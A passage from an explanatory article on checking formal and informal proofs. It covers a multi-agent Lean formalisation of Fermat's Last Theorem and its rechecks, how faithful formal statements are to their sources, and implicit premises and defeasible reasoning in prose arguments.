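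Property 1 is the cut rule applied to one theorem and its children. Applying it to the whole tree also requires that the tree have no cycles, which no single sketch can guarantee. For example, a sketch for A may import B while B is open, and a later sketch for B may import A. If the platform marks a theorem as proved only after all the children in one of its proofs are proved, A and B will stay open, which is harmless. The platform's bookkeeping provides this safeguard, not Lean's kernel.

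A false lemma can waste work, but it can't produce a false theorem. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent wrote a sketch that imported a lemma called gotsman_linial, and another agent disproved the lemma. The sketch was still valid, but it was useless because nobody could ever prove the lemma. The first agent then added the missing boundary condition to the lemma, and the corrected version completed the branch.

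### The Fermat formalisation

Anthropic used Prove2Me for a much larger proof in August 2026, after earlier attempts without it had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents in those attempts had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate.

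The successful run began on 7 August and lasted eleven days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. Humans wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Their only guidance was occasional encouragement and comments on priorities, for example that the Jacobian of a curve "sounds high priority".

The graph of statements gave the agents a shared record of what remained to be done. An agent that had forgotten the plan could look up which theorems were open and what each was for, and several agents could work in parallel without editing the same file. Every card had a description in ordinary language, so agents could also search for existing results to reuse. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files also made compilation faster.

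The proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a particular elliptic curve, the Frey curve. Wiles's methods show that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function, and a theorem of Ribet's then implies the existence of another modular form, of a kind that doesn't exist. Each of these parts became a large branch of the graph. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth.

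The last minute of the run shows how conditional verdicts combine into one proof. On the evening of 17 August, Ribet's theorem and a central part of Wiles's argument were still open, although agents had long since finished many of the proofs in both branches. At 10 p.m. an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds, the platform marked every result that still depended on it as proved, up to and including Fermat's Last Theorem.

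The finished tree has 29,511 theorems. Its proof files contain another 533,000 or so supporting lemmas, and the whole comes to about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without boilerplate. The run consumed about six billion output tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. (The platform counted about 30,300 proved theorems at the close, but some of those are outside the final tree.)

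It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the graph. The final run also used a new system for managing the agents, and Anthropic reports no controlled comparison, so The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* probably goes too far when it concludes that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models in their own smaller projects.

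A later experiment suggests that agents need a shared record but not this platform. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that 1,000 agents reproduced the formalisation with general tools and a shared database. According to a Russian article, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead agent set up five database tables in the first ten minutes, for assigning tasks, sharing plans and notes, and recording subtasks and finished work. The team completed the proof in 28.7 hours. For the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, about 750 agents built a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep.

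Anthropic gave these agents 60 statements to start with, including the goal, along with the definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. Someone had therefore already made many of the decisions about how to divide the proof, which may be the hardest part of coordinating a thousand agents.

### Why "proved" still needed a recheck

About 25 minutes after the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, a Claude agent wrote to the project's readers that the agents could not yet claim to have formalised the theorem. The platform had checked each card separately, using only the statements of its children. It had replaced each imported theorem with a stub, which is the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean had accepted each of the 29,511 proofs but had never checked them together.

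The agent wrote that a recheck had to fetch the whole tree again, recompile it away from the platform, and confirm that the type of every proof matched its card, that the graph had no cycles, and that every branch ended in theorems with no open dependencies. The axioms of each proof had to be Lean's three standard ones plus exactly the children it declared. A plain search for `sorry` would not have helped at this stage, because the stubs contain one by design.

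The team recompiled all 29,511 cards the next morning. A day later it built the whole tree as a single Lean project, replacing the stubs with the actual proofs. The build fails if any `sorry` remains or if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond the standard three. Anthropic also derived Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the card's version within the project, so a peculiar definition in the project couldn't have changed the meaning of the result.

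The team then ran comparator on the released files. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, a user gives comparator a challenge file with the statement to prove, a solution file, the names of the theorems and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator compares the statement in the challenge file with the one in the solution file, along with every definition they use, directly or indirectly. The challenge file for Fermat imported only Mathlib. Comparator also replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and the independent kernel nanoda accepted every declaration.

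Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, also compiled the code and ran the checking tool. The Next Web reports that he looked for signs of cheating by having an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof. The agent listed roughly 100 lines, which defined a tactic added for convenience. This inspection was practical only because the kernel checks nearly everything else in the 13 million lines.

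### What isolation cost

Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with human-written Lean, and Claude listed several drawbacks of proving every card in isolation. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another proof file word for word. About a fifth of all lines in those files are copies of declarations from elsewhere in the tree, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. This is probably because agents could import theorems that had their own cards, but not the supporting lemmas inside someone else's proof. There are about 18 supporting lemmas for every card.

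Another 31% of the bytes are generated preambles. They switch off some of the rules Lean would otherwise apply automatically, so that each proof's surroundings stay the same. The preambles are needed for elaboration, not for kernel checking, and in effect they make a context-dependent script behave as if it had no context.

A change in Lean itself can break a script. When the project moved from version 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%) changed, and 5,672 of those (19% of the total) needed individual repair. These repairs take work, but a broken script fails to compile, so nobody mistakes it for a proof. A lemma is always checked against a particular version, and someone who wants to reuse it years later may have to repair it first.

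A clean build of the joined proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. The proof is also hard to reuse. Claude judges that it would fail most of Mathlib's entry rules, and many of its theorems cover only the special case needed for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Some of this bulk was avoidable. In the 28.7-hour run, agents merged their work into one main branch as they went. The resulting proof is a seventh as long and took a third as many output tokens, though the newer model and the head start must account for part of the difference.

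### Whether small error rates add up

Suppose that 29,511 reviewers each checked one theorem, and that each verdict was right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others. That would be excellent work by human standards. The chance that all the verdicts are right is

0.9999^29,511 ≈ e^(−2.95) ≈ 0.052

or about 5%. On average, about three verdicts would be wrong. To have a 95% chance of no wrong verdict at all, the reviewers would need an error rate of about 1.7 in a million.

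An error rate of one in 10,000 isn't an especially pessimistic assumption. If one step in a hundred is bad and reviewers miss one bad step in a hundred, about one accepted step in 10,000 is bad.

The 5% is the chance that no verdict was wrong, not the chance that the theorem is true. A step with a gap may still have a true conclusion, and someone may be able to repair the gap, as Wiles and Taylor did. People who check mathematics also rarely check a step in isolation. They read it alongside the rest of the argument and notice when a lemma conflicts with something else they know. The overlap between their checks may help explain why Buzzard puts the chance that Wiles's original proof is correct at 99.9%, although it rests on thousands of pages that fallible people wrote and refereed. Reviewers who saw only one step each would lose much of this protection.

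A kernel's errors follow a different pattern because the same program gives every verdict. If the program is correct and the computer works properly, all 29,511 verdicts are right, and so would a million more be. Let ε be the probability that the kernel has a fault that could let it accept a bad proof. Then

P(all verdicts right) ≥ 1 − ε

for any number of theorems. A longer proof has more opportunities to run into a fault that exists, but it can't push the risk above ε. The table compares the independent reviewers with a kernel for which ε is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

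| Number of verdicts | Independent reviewers, each right with probability 0.9999 | One kernel, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | at least 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% | at least 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | at least 99% |
| 29,511 (the Fermat theorems) | 5% | at least 99% |
| 562,511 (with the supporting lemmas) | practically 0 | at least 99% |

Random hardware errors are an exception, since they can corrupt one verdict without affecting others. Repeating the whole check on another machine will very likely reveal such an error.

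When one kernel checks every lemma, a single fault can affect all of them, because any proof it has accepted might have relied on that fault. With independent reviewers, one careless reviewer leaves the other 29,510 verdicts as reliable as before. Several of the 2026 bugs made it possible for a proof of "false" to be accepted. Anything follows from "false", so one such proof is enough to prove whatever its parents need, and the error can then reach the goal.

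A fault in the kernel is easier to recover from than thousands of unrelated human mistakes, because rechecking the whole Fermat proof with a repaired kernel takes only hours. If a human reviewer turns out to have been careless, someone has to find out which theorems that person checked and read them again.

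## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a given statement, but it does not check whether that statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. A formal statement is faithful if it matches what its author or source meant. Nobody can judge this from the formula alone, because the same formula may be a faithful version of one exercise and a wrong version of another. Auditing a statement therefore requires context that checking a proof does not.

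### How a proved statement can mean something else

Take the claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. It is false, because x times 1/x is 1 whenever 1/x exists, and x times 0 is never 1. In Lean the claim becomes

∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0

and Lean accepts a one-line proof of it. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib has to give 1/0 some value, and it uses 0. The proof just takes x = 0. Anyone who writes 1/x on paper has already assumed that x isn't zero, and the formal version has to include that assumption:

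∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0

This statement is false in Lean too, as it should be. Mathlib's convention causes no problems as long as the statement excludes zero, but authors often leave that condition unstated.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) reports a similar slip by an AI agent. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. This tacitly assumes that the matrices are invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. The translation still compiled. One of two AI judges gave it 10 out of 10 for faithfulness, as did one of three human reviewers. The other two reviewers gave it 5 and 2.

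Unlike a false translation, a vacuous one is easy to prove. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise about two permutations that never move the same element and whose product is the identity. The Lean version instead requires that, for each element, exactly one of the permutations moves it. But if their product is the identity, each permutation undoes the other, so both move the same elements. No pair of permutations satisfies the hypotheses, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion.

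### An audit in six steps

For *M2F*, a system that translates whole textbooks into Lean, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, had experts compare each statement's quantifiers, hypotheses, conclusion and domain with the passage it came from. A full audit can go in this order:

1. Read the goal, ignoring its name and any comments, since the kernel ignores them too.
2. Unfold every definition the goal uses, down to ones you already know.
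3. List the hypotheses that a human source would leave implicit, such as a nonzero denominator or a connected domain, and look for each one.
4. Test edge cases such as 0, 1 and the empty set, and compute the result instead of arguing about it.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the source translate the Lean back into ordinary mathematics.
6. Compare this translation with the source, looking for what is missing and for what is new.

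The fifth step has to be blind because a translator who knows what the statement is supposed to mean can easily read that meaning into the code.

On Prove2Me, an AI agent does much of this checking through a procedure Chen and colleagues call a sub-agent read-back. The agent receives the Lean statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the source. It translates the code literally into ordinary mathematics, and a person who knows the mathematics, but not necessarily Lean, compares the translation with the source.

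Their example comes from a project on Erdős problem 390, which concerns writing n! as a product of distinct numbers larger than n. The Lean statement is that for natural numbers n < M,

IsAdmissibleEndpoint n M ↔ HasComplementProduct n M

A reader can't tell from these names what the statement claims. The agent unfolded both definitions. The left side means that some set A of distinct whole numbers, all greater than n and at most M, has the product n!. The right side means that some set B from the same range has the product M!/(n!)².

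The equivalence comes from letting B contain whatever A leaves out. For n = 5 and M = 12, A can be {10, 12}, since 10 × 12 = 120 = 5!. B then contains the remaining numbers from 6 to 12, which are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11. Their product is 33,264, which is 12!/(5!)².

The agent also listed details that a human author would probably have left out. The statement requires A and B each to exist, but not to be complements. Either set may be empty, with product 1. The hypothesis is n < M rather than n ≥ 3, so the statement also covers n = 0. In that case 0! is 1, so the empty set works for A and the set of all numbers from 1 to M works for B. Both sides are true, so including this case does no harm.

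The agent also noted that the quotient is a rational number and that its denominator is never zero. If the author had divided natural numbers instead, Lean would have rounded down, and the statement would have been false. For n = 4 and M = 6, the quotient is 720/576 = 1.25, which rounds down to 1. The empty set then satisfies the right side, but the only products available on the left are 1, 5, 6 and 30, none of which is 24.

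A read-back can be wrong, and the person comparing the two versions can miss a difference. Prove2Me requires the human who proposes a project to confirm each statement individually, without delegating the decision. A moderator also reviews the project before it opens, and people can correct the drafts until it does.

### How often statements are unfaithful

Several groups measured this in 2026, and their results range from a few per cent to more than half. Much of the spread comes from which system wrote the statements and how strictly the auditors read them.

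The highest estimate comes from Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. They used a small, seven-billion-parameter model to translate competition problems and proposed answers into Lean, and collected 314 translations that Lean had proved. An automatic check found that 73.6% were true and not trivial. One annotator also examined 45 examples from different categories by hand. Weighting those results by how common each category was gives an estimate that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful.

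Many of the other translations were true but did not express the original problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one translation was only the statement that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. Others had the form X = X.

The 43% is a rough figure. Most of it comes from one category, true arithmetic identities, which made up 40.1% of the proved statements. The annotator checked six of these and found them all faithful. Even if only 61% of the statements in that category were faithful, a sample of six would be entirely faithful about one time in twenty. The estimate is also for a small model that wasn't specialised for this work, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems.

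Zhang and colleagues tested stronger systems on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10. One system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could search Mathlib and see Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were accepted for only 57.7%. Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected. A majority agreed that 54 were unfaithful, or 23.8% of all the statements. The AI judges had wrongly rejected the other 13.

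Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average, but translations that the judges rejected accounted for 22.1 of those points. An agent that keeps changing a statement until it compiles may also change what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools and one attempt each, and over 94% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, judging alone this time, rejected 54 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54, classified only four as translation errors, and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Opus was reviewing some of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the ones GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the true error rate is unknown.

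It isn't surprising that most rejections are mistaken when the translator is good. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a judge misses 10% of wrong translations and flags 10% of correct ones. If three translations in ten are wrong, 79% of those it flags are wrong, but if only one in a hundred is wrong, that share falls to 8%. A judge that is useful for checking a weak translator therefore produces mostly false alarms when checking a strong one.

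Whole textbooks are harder to check than single statements. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited three textbook-scale formalisations by AI agents, including their own, OpenMath. An AI judge decided whether each Lean statement implied the textbook's. A second judge, from a different model family, compared the textbook with a blind back-translation of the Lean.

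| Formalisation | Subject | Statements judged directly | Diverged, direct comparison | Diverged, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | Numerical analysis | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| M2F | Mainly real and convex analysis | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
| RepoProver | Algebraic combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

OpenMath had the highest rate even though it contained no unfinished proofs or added axioms. The Lean often covered only part of a multi-part statement or added a hypothesis. In one case, the textbook stated a theorem about n × n matrices for every n, but the agent proved seven theorems, for n = 1 to 7.

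The two judging methods give similar totals, but they gave the same verdict on only 73–78% of individual statements, so the totals are more reliable than any single verdict. Two authors regraded 20 of the direct judge's verdicts and agreed with 18. In both errors, the judge wrongly flagged a statement because of the same Mathlib convention. A textbook calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and users add "there is a constant" when they need it. The judge treated the input as an extra hypothesis.

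The figure for M2F conflicts with Wang and colleagues' report that all 875 theorem statements in their evaluation passed the expert audit. The two groups checked different sets, and Meek and colleagues had textbook passages for only 30 of the 1,864 statements. For the rest, they had only the descriptions that M2F had generated, so some of the divergences may be errors in those descriptions. The experts' perfect score is still hard to reconcile with the 18 out of 20, and an independent audit against the textbooks would help resolve the conflict.

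### How strict an audit should be

Auditors also disagree about what counts as the same statement. One exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean version adds that the space has finite dimension, which the textbook assumes throughout. The experts who labelled the benchmark accepted the translation, but Zhao and colleagues reject it because the condition isn't in the exercise. Meek and colleagues instead tell their judge to count assumptions from the surrounding text as part of the statement. Their rule seems better for textbooks, since a textbook exercise is written for readers who know the book's assumptions. But the auditor needs the surrounding text to apply it.

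In the *FYAN* audit, a model breaks the source into objects, hypotheses and claims, with a quotation for each, before it receives any Lean. A program divides the Lean statement in the same way, and the model pairs up the parts. If the source assumes both x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean only has x > 0, the condition x < 1 has no match and counts as an omission. The program grades each pair from 0 to 3, and the lowest grade becomes the grade of the whole statement, so good matches can't make up for a bad one.

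Zhao and colleagues tried this audit on 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled inconsistent with their source. The audit missed 19 of the 150 inconsistent statements, while the same model asked for a direct verdict missed 27. The audit also raised 39 false alarms, compared with 8 for the direct judge. They then rechecked the labels under a stricter rule and changed 56 of the 150 "consistent" labels to inconsistent. Of those 56 translations, 36 were equivalent to the source, but showing this took an argument. On the new labels, the audit missed 46 of the 206 inconsistent statements and the direct judge missed 75. This comparison favours the audit somewhat, because the audit's grading uses the same strict rule.

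One kind of error can be detected without a judge. If a problem has exactly one answer, a faithful formal statement should be provable for at most one value. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) flags a statement when Lean accepts proofs for two different answers. In the paper's example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The translation left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean accepted a proof for 3, since 12 = 3 × 4, and another for 6, since 12 = 6 × 2.

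The test flagged 225 statements, or 6.1%, of those written by three openly available translation models. When GPT-5.6 Sol translated, the test flagged 1.8% of the problems. Two AI judges both called 187 of the 225 statements unfaithful and 17 faithful, but reversed their verdicts on all 17 when told that two answers had passed. If a problem has a unique answer, proofs of two different answers show that the formal statement is unfaithful, and here they caught errors that both judges had missed. A statement that isn't flagged may still be unfaithful, because a wrong translation can also allow only one answer, or the prover may have failed to find the second proof.

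A failed proof attempt can also reveal a faulty formal statement. When M2F couldn't prove one problem in a benchmark, Wang and colleagues investigated and found that the formal statement was inconsistent. The AI models they had used to check its meaning, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had not detected the inconsistency.

### Two false lemmas in the Fermat run

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. For an intermediate lemma, they mainly checked whether it was true as written. Anthropic describes two false lemmas that a reviewer missed on the last day.

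A Claude agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample "by computing a case" that the first had only argued about. Nobody had yet written a proof that relied on the lemma.

The second error was found about an hour and a half before the run finished. The lemma concerned maps between geometric objects whose points can be added, as on an elliptic curve. One part of it was, roughly, that if rF = rG for two maps F and G and a number r, then F = G. This holds for the maps in question if they respect addition. But one of the lemma's maps was built from an isomorphism whose type in Lean required it to match only the shapes of two objects, not their addition.

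For example, let F leave every angle on a circle unchanged and let G add half a turn. For an angle x, doubling the results gives 2x and 2x plus a full turn, which are the same angle, even though F and G are different maps. G doesn't respect addition, because it sends zero to half a turn. Similarly, shifting a map by a point P with rP = 0 gives a counterexample to the lemma.

After another agent objected, the reviewer rechecked its argument and found two mistakes. It had cancelled the multiplication by r on the wrong side, and it hadn't noticed that the isomorphism might not respect addition. The second mistake is easy to make because a mathematician would normally assume that an isomorphism in this setting respects addition. A reviewer with the right background knowledge could therefore supply the missing hypothesis without noticing.

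As in the Sensitivity Conjecture project, a false lemma could only waste the agents' time, and repairs could be quick. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement, and in less than three hours the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

### Why only a small core needs a human audit

Nobody has to check that every theorem in the Fermat proof matches the literature. If the final statement is right, a mistake in stating an intermediate lemma doesn't change it. If the lemma is false, it can't be proved, and the part of the proof that depends on it stays unfinished. If the lemma is true but weaker than the theorem it is named after, Lean accepts a proof that uses it only when what the lemma actually states is enough.

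The Fermat proof contains many such weaker lemmas, and its documentation includes a warning not to cite its versions of the theorems of Ribet, Wiles and Mazur as the classical ones. The proof also defines modularity for a chosen equation instead of in general. None of this appears in the statement of the final theorem, which is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n > 2. An auditor therefore has to check only the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers. The auditor still has to consider zero, because Lean's natural numbers include it and 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, so the theorem would be false without the word "positive".

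Prove2Me uses the same argument to limit how much people have to check. People audit a project's goal, the definitions it depends on and a few milestone lemmas, and agents can add any other lemmas they like. A proof of the goal could still be trusted if nobody audited the milestones. Chen and colleagues include them in the audit so that agents working separately don't formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, and so that later proofs can build on a version someone has already checked.

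The size of the core depends on the goal. If the goal uses a specialised concept, the auditor has to check its definition and every definition beneath it, because a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. The core is also large when people want more than one final theorem. People who formalise a textbook, for example, want to use and cite most of its theorems, so nearly every statement in it needs its own audit. A later theorem can still match the source when its proof uses a misstated theorem, provided its own statement and definitions are right. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they warn that if an auditor accepts a misstated theorem, every later proof that uses it certifies something other than what the source states.

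## Finding what a natural-language step leaves unsaid

Someone auditing a Lean statement has to look for hypotheses that a human author would leave out, such as a nonzero denominator. Anyone who checks ordinary prose has to do this at nearly every step, and the omissions are more varied. Take this step, which could come from a newspaper or a company report:

The trial found no significant side effects, so the drug is safe for children.

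A checker who receives only this sentence can't judge it reliably. One reason is that "significant" may mean either statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) or important to a patient. Suppose 300 children took the drug and 300 took a dummy pill. Four children on the drug had seizures, and none on the dummy pill did. If the drug made no difference, all four seizures would still fall in the same group about 12% of the time, which is above the 5% that researchers usually allow. So the seizures don't count as a statistically significant side effect, though a parent would call them significant.

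A side effect can also be statistically significant but unimportant. If 60 children on the drug and 30 on the dummy pill had a dry mouth, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand trials, but few parents would mind a dry mouth.

The sentence also leaves out who took part, and a trial of adults gives only indirect evidence about children. "Safe" needs a standard of comparison, because parents might accept a risk of seizures from a drug for a fatal cancer but not from a cold remedy. The checker also needs to know some medicine, such as whether children's bodies break this drug down as adults' do, and whether its worst effects would appear within weeks or only after years.

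### What the verdict can depend on

Philosophers and linguists have sorted omissions like these into types, mostly by studying conversation. One type is the implicit premise, an assumption that the step needs but the author doesn't state. Logicians call an argument with an implicit premise an enthymeme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives an example: the murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer. The missing premise is that George isn't very strong.

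A longer example in the same article comes from a New Hampshire newspaper. A Humane Society co-ordinator supported prison for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that the usual minor penalties would not be a sufficient deterrent. The argument also needs the unstated premises that penalties should deter and that prison deters better. Someone who thinks punishment should compensate victims can accept everything the co-ordinator said and still reject the conclusion.

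Authors often leave out a premise because it is too obvious to mention. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this reason in its definition of an enthymeme, quoted in *Enthymemes* (2006). But authors can also omit a premise to make an argument more persuasive. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) cites Walton and Reed's observation that speakers prefer not to state reasons that look weak, and Reboul's view that readers who reconstruct an unstated message take it for their own idea and so believe it more readily. If Reboul is right, a checker who fills a gap in an argument may find the argument more convincing as a result.

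Some words have several senses, and a step that uses such a word may be valid in only one of them. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but nothing about the occasion can tell that a male person or animal either can't break a bad habit or has part of his body caught in a tool. To know exactly what the speaker said, the hearer also needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and which sense the phrase had.

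Other words have one sense but need a missing detail. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives the example of "many", since how many things count as many depends on what they are. "Safe" in the drug step also needs a missing detail. A dictionary doesn't help much with such words, because the author has to state the comparison.

Words such as "I", "this" and "now", which philosophers call indexicals, take their reference from the situation. They differ from ambiguous words. "Bank" has a short, fixed list of meanings, whereas "you" has a single meaning that picks out a different person on each occasion. In *Demonstratives* (1989), the philosopher David Kaplan explains this with two layers of meaning:

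character: context → content

content: circumstance → true or false

The character of a sentence is the rule that speakers learn with the language, for example that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. In a context where Mary says "I was insulted yesterday" on 5 December, the content is that Mary was insulted on 4 December. Whether that content is true depends on the circumstance, meaning what actually happened. If John says the same sentence a day later, the character is the same, but the content is that John was insulted on 5 December.

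This is a problem for anyone who cuts a long argument into pieces, because copying a sentence word for word can change its content. Frege noticed that someone who makes a statement using "today" has to use "yesterday" to say the same thing the next day. Even the inference "P, therefore P" can fail if the context shifts partway through. Someone who says "It is exactly noon now, so it is exactly noon now" may be right in the first half of the sentence and wrong in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, Kaplan avoids this by evaluating sentences at a fixed context rather than utterances, which take time.

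A writer can usually fix this easily by using a sentence that has the same content in every context. Kaplan's example is "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", and he recommends such sentences to people who want to leave historical records. Someone writing a medical report can likewise replace "this dose" with "10 milligrams a day".

"All" and "none" usually have a range that the author leaves unstated. In a report on the trial, "everyone recovered" means that every participant recovered. In the drug step, "no significant side effects" covers only the effects that the doctors looked for, in these patients, during the weeks of the trial. The range of "children" is unclear too. "Safe for children" could mean safe for every child, or it could be what philosophers call a generic, like "birds fly", which can be true despite exceptions. Only the generic reading allows for a few children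 who react badly.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. The usual test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains, is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see what it still takes for granted. "China has stopped stockpiling metals", "China hasn't stopped stockpiling metals" and "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" all suggest that China used to stockpile metals.

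The drug step presupposes that there is one identifiable trial. If the company ran five trials and four found harm, the phrase "the trial" hides a choice the checker would want to know about. If there was no trial, Bertrand Russell would have called the premise false, while P. F. Strawson would have said it was neither true nor false. On either view, a checker should not rely on the premise.

Speakers also convey things they neither state nor presuppose. Grice calls these implicatures and explains them by the assumption that people in a conversation are trying to be helpful. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader infers that the student is no good at philosophy, since the teacher must know more and have a reason for not writing it down.

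In irony, the speaker means roughly the opposite of the words. Grice's example is "X is a fine friend", which A says after X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival. The drug step could be ironic too. If it appeared in a column that had just described a week-long trial on twelve healthy men, the writer would be mocking the inference, but a checker who saw only the sentence would think the writer accepted it.

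The last type is general knowledge, the facts about the world that the author expects any suitable reader to know. Grice includes it among the things a hearer uses to work out an implicature, and adds that both people must have the information and must know or assume that the other has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who can email Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, or write to both in one message. They learn the same fact either way, but only the joint message makes it common ground between them.

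An author writing for paediatricians can reasonably leave out how children differ from adults, because those readers already know it. For a checker with a different background, the omission is a gap in the step.

### Why a good step can still be overturned

Suppose the author has fixed all of this. The trial had 600 children, "significant" means statistically significant at the 5% level, and "safe" means no more dangerous than the medicine doctors prescribe now. The step looks reasonable. Then, forty pages later, the author reports that a second, larger trial found liver damage in one child in fifty.

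No word has changed its meaning, and the stated premise is still true, but the conclusion no longer looks credible. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The inference about Smoothy the swan was another example.

The article also describes one way to make the difference from deduction precise. Let M(Γ) be the set of all situations in which the premises Γ are true, and let N(Γ) be the most normal situations among them. Then a conclusion φ

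- follows deductively from Γ if φ is true throughout M(Γ);
- follows defeasibly from Γ if φ is true throughout N(Γ).

Adding a premise ψ can only remove situations from M(Γ). If φ was true in all of them, it is true in all that remain, which is why the weakening rule holds for formal proofs. But ψ may exclude every situation in N(Γ), and the most normal of those left may be quite different. In the most normal situations where the first trial found nothing, the drug is safe. The sentence about liver damage excludes these situations, and in the most normal of those that remain, the drug harms children.

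Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an everyday example from perception, in which someone believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey. Pollock also distinguished two ways new information can defeat such a belief. A rebutting defeater, such as the liver damage, is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. If a thing looks red and you then learn that the room has red lighting, you have no evidence that the thing isn't red, but its looking red is no longer a strong reason to believe that it is. The drug step has an undercutting defeater if the clinics lost half of their follow-up records.

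Undercutting defeaters are probably easier for an isolated checker to miss, since they needn't mention the conclusion. Someone who searches a long report for every passage about the drug's safety might miss a remark about record-keeping in an appendix.

The problem is hard to remove by adding every exception to the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this for scientific laws that hold only when nothing interferes. Listing the exceptions would make each law extremely cumbersome, and there are some that nobody has met yet or can imagine. Legal reasoning has the same difficulty. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that unusual circumstances can defeat a claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition of a contract applies, and that a judge has to decide from the facts the two parties choose to present.

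People therefore reason as if nothing unusual were happening. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, noticed this in puzzles about crossing a river by canoe, where everyone assumes that there is no bridge. He turned the habit into a logical principle called circumscription, which lets people assume that a situation has no oddities beyond those their information requires. Because this assumption depends on all the information a person has, a checker who has seen only part of an argument may apply it correctly and still reach a verdict that the rest of the argument overturns.

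Ambiguity is a much milder problem. In the tuition-fee argument, a one-line definition of "rich" would resolve it. A useful test is to fix the meaning of every word and ask whether more information could still change the verdict on the step. If it couldn't, the step needed only a definition. Otherwise the step is defeasible, and a checker can at most assess how well the stated premises support the conclusion, as the judges of the movie review did.

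### How far readers agree about a single step

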